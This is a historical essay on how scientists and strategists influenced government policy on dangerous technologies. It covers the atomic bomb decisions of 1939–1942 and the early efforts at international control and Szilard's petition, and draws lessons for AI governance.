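# How technical experts have influenced state policy on dangerous technologies, and what it teaches about AI governance

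## How experts reach governments, and how to tell whether they mattered

In 1939, émigré physicists in the United States began warning officials that an atomic bomb might be possible. Technical experts have since tried to influence government policy on the hydrogen bomb, ballistic missiles, nuclear testing, chemical and biological weapons, and genetic engineering. A technical expert here is a scientist, engineer or professional strategist whose standing comes from specialist knowledge rather than an official position. Some wanted a weapon built, others wanted it banned, and several helped create a danger they later fought. AI researchers have been warning governments since 2023, and the older cases are the closest thing to evidence about what effect such warnings have.

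That evidence is easy to misread, because a president may receive a scientist warmly and then do nothing, or may do exactly what the scientist recommended, but for unrelated reasons.

### Why states depend on experts

Primack and von Hippel (1974) point out in *Advice and Dissent* that people cannot smell plutonium or taste asbestos, so they have to trust whoever can detect them. A head of government facing a new technology is in much the same position, and has to rely on others to judge whether the device will work, how soon, and who else could build it. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Peter Haas (1992) argues that leaders in such cases lack an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it, rather than raw data or a guess about a rival's intentions. Specialists have to provide that account. Without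 it, leaders can at best list the possible outcomes, without knowing how probable each one is.

Governments employ many specialists of their own. The US federal government had about 124,000 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and about 238,000 in 1983, according to Haas. So a shortage of information is rarely the problem at the top. In their chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, Primack and von Hippel attribute the problem to the chain of command, in which a report passes through several layers of officials. Each official can delete from it, few have anything to add, and the leader ends up choosing among options that subordinates prepared. A scientist with a secure job elsewhere can tell the leader what the subordinates left out. Under Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, this was part of the role of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a White House panel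 of scientists that existed from 1957 to 1973.

Leaders also consult experts for less flattering reasons. Haas notes that some want material to justify a policy they have already chosen, and that they can use the advice to spread the blame if the policy goes wrong.

### Inside and outside advisers

An inside adviser is an expert who advises through an official post, panel or security clearance. An outside adviser has no official role and works through the press, legislators, petitions or private contacts. As von Hippel and Primack (1972) observe in *Public Interest Science*, the same person can be both at different times, but the two positions differ a good deal in what they allow an adviser to do.

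Insiders have better access to officials than outsiders do. In the United States in the 1960s, a few hundred scientists sat on overlapping committees and knew one another, and they could get an idea from a laboratory to a senior official by telephone within days. Outsiders had to reach a distracted public through news media that routinely reported the views of officials but not those of unknown scientists.

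Advisers inside government are less free to speak publicly, because the executive branch decides whether to publish their reports. In the case of the supersonic transport, an airliner that the US government was then paying to develop, a panel advising President Nixon concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. The project's director, William Magruder, nonetheless told a congressional committee that the government's scientific advisers saw no evidence of likely significant harm to the environment. The panel's report came out eight months after it was finished, and only because Congressman Henry Reuss pressed hard for it. The physicist Richard Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee who had chaired a secret review of the same aircraft, was still able to testify against the project by using only public sources. He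 compared himself to a lawyer with several clients.

Few insiders did anything like that. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of their book, Primack and von Hippel report that the advisers in their case studies directly contradicted officials only after those officials had misrepresented them by name. The usual penalty for going public was loss of access, and advisers feared that a more pliable colleague would replace them. Outsiders have no such access to lose, though they may be opposing the agency that pays for their research. Primack and von Hippel think insiders overrate the future influence they are protecting, because it hasn't been tested, while the odds of winning a hard fight today are visible. This is a shrewd point, but both men were campaigning for scientists to speak out, and their method would tend to miss an insider's quiet success.

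### Six routes into government

Experts have used six main routes, often several at once.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Private warning | Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of a uranium bomb. |
| Official committee | A PSAC panel advised President Kennedy in 1963 to work towards eliminating long-lasting toxic pesticides. |
| Public evidence and campaigning | Colorado scientists told Denver in the late 1960s what could happen if an aircraft hit the nerve gas stored near its airport. |
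| Ideas carried into office by a network | American arms control theorists supplied the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. |
| Contacts across borders | Western and Soviet scientists met privately at the Pugwash Conferences from 1957. |
| Self-restraint or resignation | Molecular biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments in 1974. |

The pesticide panel shows how the routes combine. Rachel Carson, a biologist with no official role, published *Silent Spring* as a series of magazine articles in June 1962. Garwin read them, handed out copies at the next PSAC meeting and urged an independent study. Kennedy expressed concern, and his science adviser appointed a panel, which spent eight months on the question, including most of a day with Carson. A National Academy of Sciences committee had already studied pesticides and wildlife, but it could publish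 nothing without unanimous approval and had produced two thin pages on wildlife losses from pest control in farming. Primack and von Hippel conclude that without Carson the government would probably have kept relying on advice of that quality. In their experience, official committees rarely raise new issues, so outsiders have to.

Campaigning works better on some issues than on others. The Army first tried to reassure Denver, then proposed to ship the gas across the country and dump it at sea, and finally agreed to destroy it. Von Hippel and Primack attribute the success partly to the number of people in personal danger and partly to how little the Army had to give up. Fights over programmes worth billions of dollars, such as missile defence, were long and needed large numbers of citizens as well as scientists.

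Resigning has influenced governments less than one might expect, at least when experts do it privately. In the summer of 1966, Jason, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon, wrote a secret report arguing that the bombing of North Vietnam was ineffective. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara attached its conclusions to a memorandum opposing more bombing, but he failed to persuade President Johnson, and the bombing continued. McNamara later left the Pentagon. The government did partly adopt a related idea that the scientists had endorsed, an electronic barrier along South Vietnam's northern borders. One of the study's leaders was so embittered that he gave up all his government advisory posts. This ended his own access, and a resignation puts pressure on a government only if other people hear of it.

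### Networks and timing

Some experts act as members of a group that outlasts any one letter or committee. Haas calls such a group an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and what would ease it, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a policy aim. A group needs all four to qualify. Economists are a profession but not an epistemic community, since they agree on methods but not on goals, though the followers of one school of development economics might qualify. An interest group has goals but no shared account of causes. Haas adds a test to distinguish the two: members of an epistemic community, unlike a lobby, would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined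 their beliefs about causes.

That is a demanding standard, and real networks are less unified. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, uses nearly the same definition for the Americans who developed nuclear arms control, but describes them as several factions that found common ground against shared rivals. Haas also notes that agreement among experts does not make them right. His approach explains why their view prevails without judging whether it is correct. Usually, members come to hold advisory and regulatory posts, and they can bring a mistaken view into government the same way.

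Experts' influence also depends on timing. Policy windows are short periods in which events make a normally unacceptable proposal possible, and most close before anyone uses them. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account of policymaking in Washington, which *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) sets out in detail. Kingdon described three more or less independent streams: problems that catch attention, solutions that specialists have been refining among themselves, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and the motives of those in power. Major change becomes likely when all three meet. Attention fades quickly while workable solutions take years to develop, so the solution generally has to exist before the crisis does.

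A disaster doesn't guarantee an opening for policy change either. Signé's (2026) review of this literature, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, cites findings that the effect of a shock depends on how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to act on it. The campaign against the supersonic transport fits this pattern. The physicist William Shurcliff and a few others had denounced the aircraft for years, but their case carried real political weight only after the new environmental movement adopted the aircraft as a symbol.

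### Four tests and a counterfactual

Four questions help establish how much influence an expert had: Was the expert heard? Did the government take up the issue? Did the expert's advice shape the decision? Did the danger itself change? These questions should be kept separate because, according to Signé's review, issues often reach a government's agenda and go no further, and adopted policies often fall short in practice.

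Different tests of whether an expert mattered can give very different answers, as an invented case shows. A chemist works out that a cheap new type of reactor would let a small group make a nerve agent, and she asks the interior minister to require a licence to sell it. The minister listens for an hour, asks sensible questions and sends a letter of thanks, but no official takes charge and the ministry never discusses reactors again. Next year's security bill doesn't mention licences. It pays for border scanners, which the customs service had requested long before her visit. Sales of the reactor double. Twenty years later she writes in her memoirs, accurately, that she briefed the minister and that the government tightened security within a year.

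The pesticide panel did much better. Kennedy read its report, released it on 15 May 1963 and asked the agencies concerned to carry out its recommendations, which answers the first three questions. The danger fell more slowly. While the panel was still sitting, the Department of Agriculture ignored its strong objections and sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, on schedule with a chemical considerably more toxic than DDT. Curbing the commercial misuse of persistent pesticides took roughly another decade of effort, much of it by lawyers and activist scientists.

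All four tests depend on what would probably have happened if the experts had not acted. For the invented chemist, the bill and the sales would have been the same. Real cases are harder to judge. Haas recommends tracing what the experts believed and whom they reached, identifying the credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and then trying to explain the decision without the experts' influence. He also recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the years before they appeared with the years after. Few such comparisons are possible for nuclear weapons, because so few states have had to decide.

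Von Hippel and Primack credit the end of American crop destruction and defoliation in South Vietnam to a group of scientists who came back from the country with photographs and a detailed report of the devastation. A page later, the two writers say that biologists had protested for years and that people listened only once the public was disgusted with the whole war. Both accounts may be right, but the first implies that the programme would have continued without the scientists, while the second implies that it was already in trouble and that the scientists affected when it ended and the reason given. Many claims that experts caused a decision similarly reduce to claims that they hastened it. Hastening a decision can still matter a great deal if the danger is growing in the meantime.

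### Biases in the record

Much of what we know about scientific advice comes from the advisers. Their recollections are indispensable because the advisers were present and the files often stayed secret, but these accounts cover what the advisers did more fully than what changed as a result. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin lists among his activities satellite imaging that replaced generations of film-return systems, a 1967 paper on reforming American health care with digital technology, and a design for floating airports. These clearly did not matter equally, and a reader needs other evidence to tell which of them altered a decision. Insiders can also misjudge their influence while they are still advising, and Von Hippel and Primack warned them not to confuse it with prestige.

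Case selection is a worse problem, because care within a single case cannot fix it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most research on these networks for looking narrowly at groups of scientists and relying on single case studies. Historians and political scientists tend to pick cases where something happened, partly because a warning that was filed and forgotten leaves little to study. Von Hippel and Primack admit, after presenting their successes, that they could just as easily have compiled a list of protests with little effect, and Haas reports that earlier studies found scientists' influence on American policy slight and short-lived at best. Successes can also be missed, since nobody may think to study a weapon that an adviser quietly talked a government out of building. Famous cases can therefore show how influence works, but not how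 likely the next warning is to succeed.

Agreement between officials and their advisers is little proof that the advice had influence, because officials tend to pick advisers who share their politics and may already want the advice they get. In October 1969 Robert Finch, the US health secretary, had to ban the sweetener cyclamate from food because it caused cancer in animals, but he overruled the Food and Drug Administration and let companies keep selling it as a non-prescription treatment for diabetes and obesity. After announcing the decision, he convened a committee of experts, who found that he was right. When a congressional investigation harshly criticized the decision, the committee met again and reversed itself with essentially no new evidence, and its advice matched the policy both times.

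Better evidence of influence comes from cases in which experts told leaders something unwelcome and the leaders changed course. Even a committee that a leader convenes for show can occasionally provide such evidence. Haas points out that experts called in for political reasons sometimes move policy towards goals their patrons had not intended.

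## Persuading governments to build the atomic bomb, 1933–1942

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, spent much of the 1930s trying to interest people in a weapon that nobody knew how to build. In September 1933 he imagined a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, striking an atom and making it release two more neutrons, which would strike two more atoms, and so on. This chain reaction would grow very fast and could release enormous energy. *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) notes that he had the idea five years before the discovery of fission, the splitting of a nucleus, which turned out to be the reaction he needed.

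### Szilard's patent and the attempt at secrecy

Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. The War Office refused, and the Admiralty agreed only in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace that Szilard probably hoped the patent procedure would force military and technical officials to look at his idea and pay for research. They didn't, and Wellerstein thinks they had good reason, because the patent presupposed a nuclear process no one had observed and Szilard wanted to start looking for it in iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table.

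After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

Fermi gave way for a time, but the plan also needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris. Szilard wrote to him in February 1939 that a cable might follow. None came for weeks, and the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. At the end of March, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them and friendly laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Leading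 British physicists agreed to help. Joliot-Curie refused, partly on principle and partly because a mistaken American news release had convinced his team that the secret was already out. The proposal also seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and Weart suspects that the French would have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Niels Bohr.

In April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

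Szilard had more success in persuading physicists to withhold results in 1940. At Columbia, Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor to slow neutrons, so that they split uranium more readily. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper explaining how a reactor could make a new bomb material, later named plutonium. By that summer, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers for screening, and American physicists were censoring themselves without government involvement.

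Weart thinks the graphite secret could conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German physicists measured graphite wrongly and came to depend on heavy water, which was very scarce. Ord (2022) casts doubt on this in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, noting that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite figures in a prominent American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently never noticed. Turner's silence did not keep the plutonium route from the Germans, since Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked it out in Berlin in July 1940 (Walker 2005, *Eine Waffenschmiede?*). Secrecy also largely failed against the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals, and a spy in London, John Cairncross, sent Moscow a summary of the British findings in September 1941, about when American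 scientists first saw them.

In a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, Grace examined Szilard's reputation for foreseeing a danger and reducing it. In the summary in MIRI's *New report*, she credits him with several important predictions but finds that his patent neither hid the idea nor drew the military's attention to it. Judging by the odds at the time, his later secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

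### The Einstein letter

In the summer of 1939 Szilard and two fellow Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), Einstein and Szilard asked Roosevelt to appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep government departments informed, look after the supply of uranium ore and find private money for university experiments. They called a bomb conceivable but "much less certain" than a chain reaction, and thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to be carried into port by ship. These requests and doubts make it hard to believe that the letter started the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. It is often described that way, including by the US National Archives in its notes to *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939).

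Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October 1939. Eight days later, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (Roosevelt, 1939) announced a board made up of Bureau of Standards head Lyman Briggs and representatives of the Army and Navy. Roosevelt had acted on the warning and given the physicists roughly what they requested, which was very little. Briggs's committee rarely met. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years after the letter and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after that.

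### Why critical mass mattered

A lump of uranium produces neutrons throughout its volume and loses them through its surface. In a small lump, most neutrons escape before splitting another nucleus, and the reaction dies out. As the lump gets bigger, its volume grows faster than its surface, so at a certain mass, called the critical mass, production matches loss. Smaller lumps are safe to handle, but larger ones can explode. The critical mass matters to a government because it largely determines how much the material costs, how long a factory needs to make it, and whether an aircraft can carry the bomb.

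In 1939 physicists estimated the critical mass of uranium, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction, in tons. Ord cites a published estimate by Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, of 44 tons, or 13 with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back.

In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. This isotope splits easily but makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. The other 99.3% is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they also explained why a bomb using slowed neutrons would fizzle. Each step of the reaction would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, and the heat would blow the uranium apart before it released much more energy than ordinary explosive. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would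 drive the reaction. Each step would take a few billionths of a second, and much of the energy would come out before the metal could expand.

They then assumed that almost every collision splits a nucleus and releases 2.3 neutrons, and that each nucleus presents a target area of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. On those assumptions, a neutron travels 2.6 centimetres on average before it hits a nucleus. The critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that size weighs 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms and traces the error to their overestimate of the target area. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, a radius about four times too small made the mass more than sixty times too small.

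The amount of uranium needed also affected how practical the bomb was. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separating tubes would yield 100 grams of fairly pure uranium-235 a day. In ten days, such a plant could produce enough for the one-kilogram bomb they suggested, but 46 kilograms would take about fifteen months. They called the critical size the only uncertainty, admitted that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and proposed separating a small sample to settle the question.

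Mark Oliphant, the head of Frisch and Peierls's department, passed their memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on air warfare. Tizard had the physicist George Thomson set up a group to investigate. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not be members, so Thomson used them as consultants. The group, code-named MAUD, began with "more skepticism than belief" and reported in the summer of 1941. The MAUD Committee (1941) now thought that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and that a bomber could carry the weapon. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough uranium-235 for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

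| Estimate | Uranium needed | Explosive force |
|---|---|---|
| Perrin, May 1939 | 44 tons, or 13 with a reflector | No figure |
| Frisch and Peierls, early 1940 | Critical mass 0.6 kg; bomb of about 1 kg or more | Several thousand tons of dynamite for a 5 kg bomb |
| MAUD Committee, summer 1941 | About 11 kg for a bomb | 1,800 tons of TNT |
| Modern value | Critical mass about 46 kg without a reflector | – |
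| Hiroshima bomb, 1945 | 64 kg, enriched to 80% uranium-235 | About 13,000 tons of TNT |

The MAUD Committee was too optimistic about almost everything except the force of the explosion. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times the committee's estimate. Even so, officials could act on its report because it described a factory, with a price and a completion date that fell within the war. Einstein had given Roosevelt less to act on, telling him that a new kind of bomb might be possible but might not fit in an aircraft.

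Officials probably did not need the estimate of the critical mass to be so low. When an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton checked the British work that autumn, it could only place the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms, and the programme went ahead anyway. The decision seems to have depended on the critical mass being kilograms rather than tons, and Frisch and Peierls had got that right.

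### Vannevar Bush and the decision in Washington

The British findings still had to reach someone who could act on them. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the National Defense Research Committee, which had absorbed Briggs's group in 1940. According to Ord, Bush at first held the programme back, as Briggs did. American reviewers had told Bush that a reactor looked feasible, but that a bomb seemed too difficult to justify the effort during the war.

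Accounts differ on what changed Bush's mind. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* stresses the high standing of the British scientists in Washington and a draft that Bush received from his London office in July 1941, days after a disappointing American review. Ord and Wellerstein give more weight to Oliphant, who flew over to find out why the Americans had not responded. He discovered that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant then went round persuading people himself, including the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence. These accounts are compatible, since Bush had the argument on paper by July and Oliphant's visit gave him American colleagues who were pressing it.

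Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, before Compton's committee had finished. He set out the British findings, the likely cost and duration, and how uncertain it all was. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official US history, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not beyond research and development. Production would need a further decision. Roosevelt sent a handwritten "OK" on Compton's findings in January 1942 and urged speed in March (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). The Army took over later that year, and large-scale spending began.

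Bush also controlled who could discuss policy. Roosevelt restricted these discussions to a small group that included Bush, the vice president and the secretary of war. Bush told the atomic scientists to build the bomb and leave decisions about its use to others, so the physicists who had persuaded the government to act lost much of their say in what it did next. Ord considers this a serious mistake and notes, citing Bush's diaries, that one of Bush's aims was to silence Lawrence and Compton.

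The MAUD report is a much more plausible cause of the American bomb than the Einstein letter. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb's timetable would have changed much if Einstein had never written, because the Navy or Bush's organisation would soon have set up a similar committee. Grace likewise found no sign that Briggs's committee caused the later acceleration. Ord fairly gives Szilard the largest role in first getting the US government involved in 1939, but that explains little about why policy changed in 1941. The British report reached officials who had just received discouraging advice, and within three months they changed course. Pearl Harbor cannot explain that change, because it came two months after the October meeting, though it surely made the much larger sums of 1942 easier to approve.

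### Did the scientists hasten the bomb?

Fear of a German bomb drove most of this work, but Germany never came close to building one. The German army began nuclear research in 1939. In December 1941, with the war going badly, the army's weapons office told its researchers to concentrate on projects that would produce results within about nine months. *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) describes a review that winter that found Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to affect the war. The army handed the project to a civilian research council. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, reached the same conclusion as the review after meeting the physicists in June 1942, though he kept funding their research. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023) puts the total cost at about $2 million, roughly a thousandth of the American figure.

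The same article argues that the German physicists deliberately avoided progress so as not to interest politicians in a bomb. Walker's evidence fits this poorly. It includes a 1941 patent application in which Weizsäcker explained how elements made in a reactor could serve as explosives, and Walker concludes that the physicists knew where their work could lead and were ambivalent about it. Werner Heisenberg, the Germans' leading theorist, never calculated a precise critical mass, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), so Speer had no equivalent of the British MAUD figures. A good estimate might not have changed his mind, since even the Americans finished only after Germany had surrendered.

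In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield concludes that the Allied scientists were in a mistaken race, because the rival effort used to justify their crash programme was much smaller than they believed. In his view, their main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He argues that without their advocacy the United States would not have made such an effort during the war, and that in peacetime it would have struggled to justify spending 0.4% of national income on the project in a single year. The Soviet Union caught up by 1949 only because it had stolen so much from the Americans.

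One difficulty with Belfield's criticism is that Roosevelt gave Bush his go-ahead in October 1941, before the Germans had downgraded their project, so no spy could have reported the downgrade in time. The available signs were alarming, since German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines and was collecting heavy water. Ord considers the race reasonable on this evidence, and points out that a German reactor experiment showed a gain in neutrons in April 1942, three months before an American one did. The criticism has more force from mid-1942, because nearly all the money was spent after Germany had given up on a wartime bomb. Ord is puzzled that the Allies did so little to spy on the German programme before 1944. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

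The estimate of a decade is also shaky because it assumes that no government would have paid for a bomb in peacetime. The MAUD Committee wrote that no nation would risk being caught without such a weapon, even if the war ended before one was ready. The idea would also have been hard to suppress. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another in early 1939, and five major powers had nuclear programmes during the war. Belfield himself mentions that the Apollo moon programme, which the United States paid for in peacetime, reached the same share of national income.

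His point about Soviet spying is harder to dismiss. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, which seems to make a ten-year delay unlikely. But that estimate assumes the United States built the bomb. Without the Manhattan Project, Soviet physicists would have had no American designs to copy, and Stalin would not have had Hiroshima as proof that the enormous expense would pay off. A delay of several years is therefore quite plausible, and ten years is possible but towards the high end.

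A much shorter delay could also have mattered. The first test took place in July 1945, and Japan surrendered in August. Ord thinks individuals may have shifted the date of a working bomb by a year or more. If Briggs's copy of the MAUD report had stayed in his files through the winter of 1941, the United States might well have ended the war without an atomic bomb.

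## Trying to prevent a nuclear arms race, 1944–1946

The physicists who persuaded Britain and the United States to build the bomb were thinking mainly about Germany. From late 1943, some of them began to ask what would happen once the Soviet Union had a bomb too. Many came to favor international control, which means placing a dangerous technology under an international body instead of separate states. They took the idea to two heads of government, argued for it in secret reports, and eventually drafted an official American proposal. These efforts did not prevent the arms race, but many of the same scientists campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy within the United States.

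### Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, the most famous living physicist after Einstein, escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. He soon visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer directed the bomb's design. In lectures printed by The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's first serious question there was, "Is it really big enough?" Bohr hoped that a weapon this dangerous would give rival states a reason to cooperate.

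In July 1944, Bohr wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, the main passages of which he later published in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He argued that nuclear weapons would be a permanent danger and that any Western lead in them would be temporary. To prevent a secret competition, he wrote, states would have to open their industries and military preparations to one another, and no state would do that without a guarantee of its own security. He thought the West could find out whether other states were sincere only by raising the question with them. Bohr wanted this done early, while the countries were still allies, and warned in a second memorandum that a later offer might look like coercion. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr wanted Roosevelt or a trusted envoy to speak privately to Stalin. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of this period written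 with AI in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note that Bohr gave no details of how control would work.

Bohr worked through private contacts, chiefly Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and the US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter. They got him a meeting with Churchill in May 1944, but Churchill bickered with his own science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr had little chance to speak. Roosevelt gave him a long, friendly hearing in August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

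On 19 September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the project and agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Bohr had not suggested telling the world, but his idea was garbled as it was passed on. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) shows that three days after Hyde Park, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, thought Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, the use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by Britain and the United States alone, which was close to the opposite of what Bohr had proposed. Bohr had also suggested that scientists who knew one another could make the first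 unofficial contact with the Soviet side, and this infuriated Churchill. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Churchill wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bush discussed the matter with General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and reported in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that both saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret work.

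Accounts differ on whether Bohr persuaded Roosevelt. Von Hippel writes that Roosevelt was interested and Churchill vetoed the idea, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe think Bohr's main effect was to make Roosevelt see him as a possible security risk. Bush's memorandum fits their view better, since it describes Roosevelt as "very much disturbed" about security. But by then Roosevelt had spent several days with Churchill and may have picked up the worry from him.

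Bush and his deputy James Conant had reached conclusions fairly close to Bohr's. That same month they advised the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. Roosevelt made his agreement with Churchill without hearing this advice. When he raised the subject with Bush, Bush felt unable to speak freely because Cherwell was in the room. The agreement was so secret that after Roosevelt's death American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill supplied a photograph of it (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

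A private approach to Stalin would have risked little, because he already knew about the project from his spies and had started his own in 1943. For the same reason, he would not have been much impressed if Roosevelt had confided in him. Stalin gave his programme top priority only after Hiroshima, so Bohr was probably right that 1944 was a better time to ask than 1946. But it is hard to find evidence that Stalin would have agreed.

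### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work on the reactors that made plutonium. Their director, Arthur Compton, let James Franck lead a study of the bomb's political consequences. Franck was a refugee who had worked on German poison gas in the First World War. The study's seven members included Leo Szilard, the physicist who initiated the Einstein letter.

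In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. Nor could it do so by buying up uranium, because the Soviet Union was bound to find some on its own territory. They thought a larger arsenal would not bring safety either, since a frightened rival might strike first. Without an international agreement, the only protection they could think of was to scatter America's cities and industries across the country. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, while Groves, who knew more secrets than any of them, usually predicted twenty. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

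The Franck Report asked the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The report argued that a surprise attack would make it hard to trust an American offer to abolish the weapon. For readers who thought international control was hopeless, it added that the United States should not yet reveal the bomb at all, because revealing it would start the race and every month of delay would lengthen the American lead. This second argument was weaker than the scientists knew, because it depended on the Soviet Union having to guess whether a bomb would work.

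Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016). Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which was advising the president on atomic policy, and referred the question to its Scientific Panel: Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Four days later the panel replied, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They mentioned their obligation to save American lives. Despite giving this advice, they also said that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

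The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting them to suggest ways to cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee accepted the panel's advice on using the bomb. According to an official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the committee reduced the other recommendation to a suggestion that President Truman mention a new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference. Truman did so in July, leaving his interpreter behind to keep the conversation casual, which Oppenheimer thought "was carrying casualness rather far".

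The Franck group got a hearing, but Stimson's committee instead asked the panel whether a demonstration could end the war as effectively as bombing a city. As von Hippel points out, this question left out the main concern in Chicago, which was what the Soviet Union would conclude from a secret decision and a surprise attack. Inside advisers answered the committee's question, and their answer prevailed.

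### Szilard's petition

Szilard had tried a more direct route that spring by taking a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes refused to pass it on. Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman, toning it down over several drafts to gain signatures. He and 69 colleagues signed the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which no longer opposed every use of the bomb. They asked Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility of setting a precedent.

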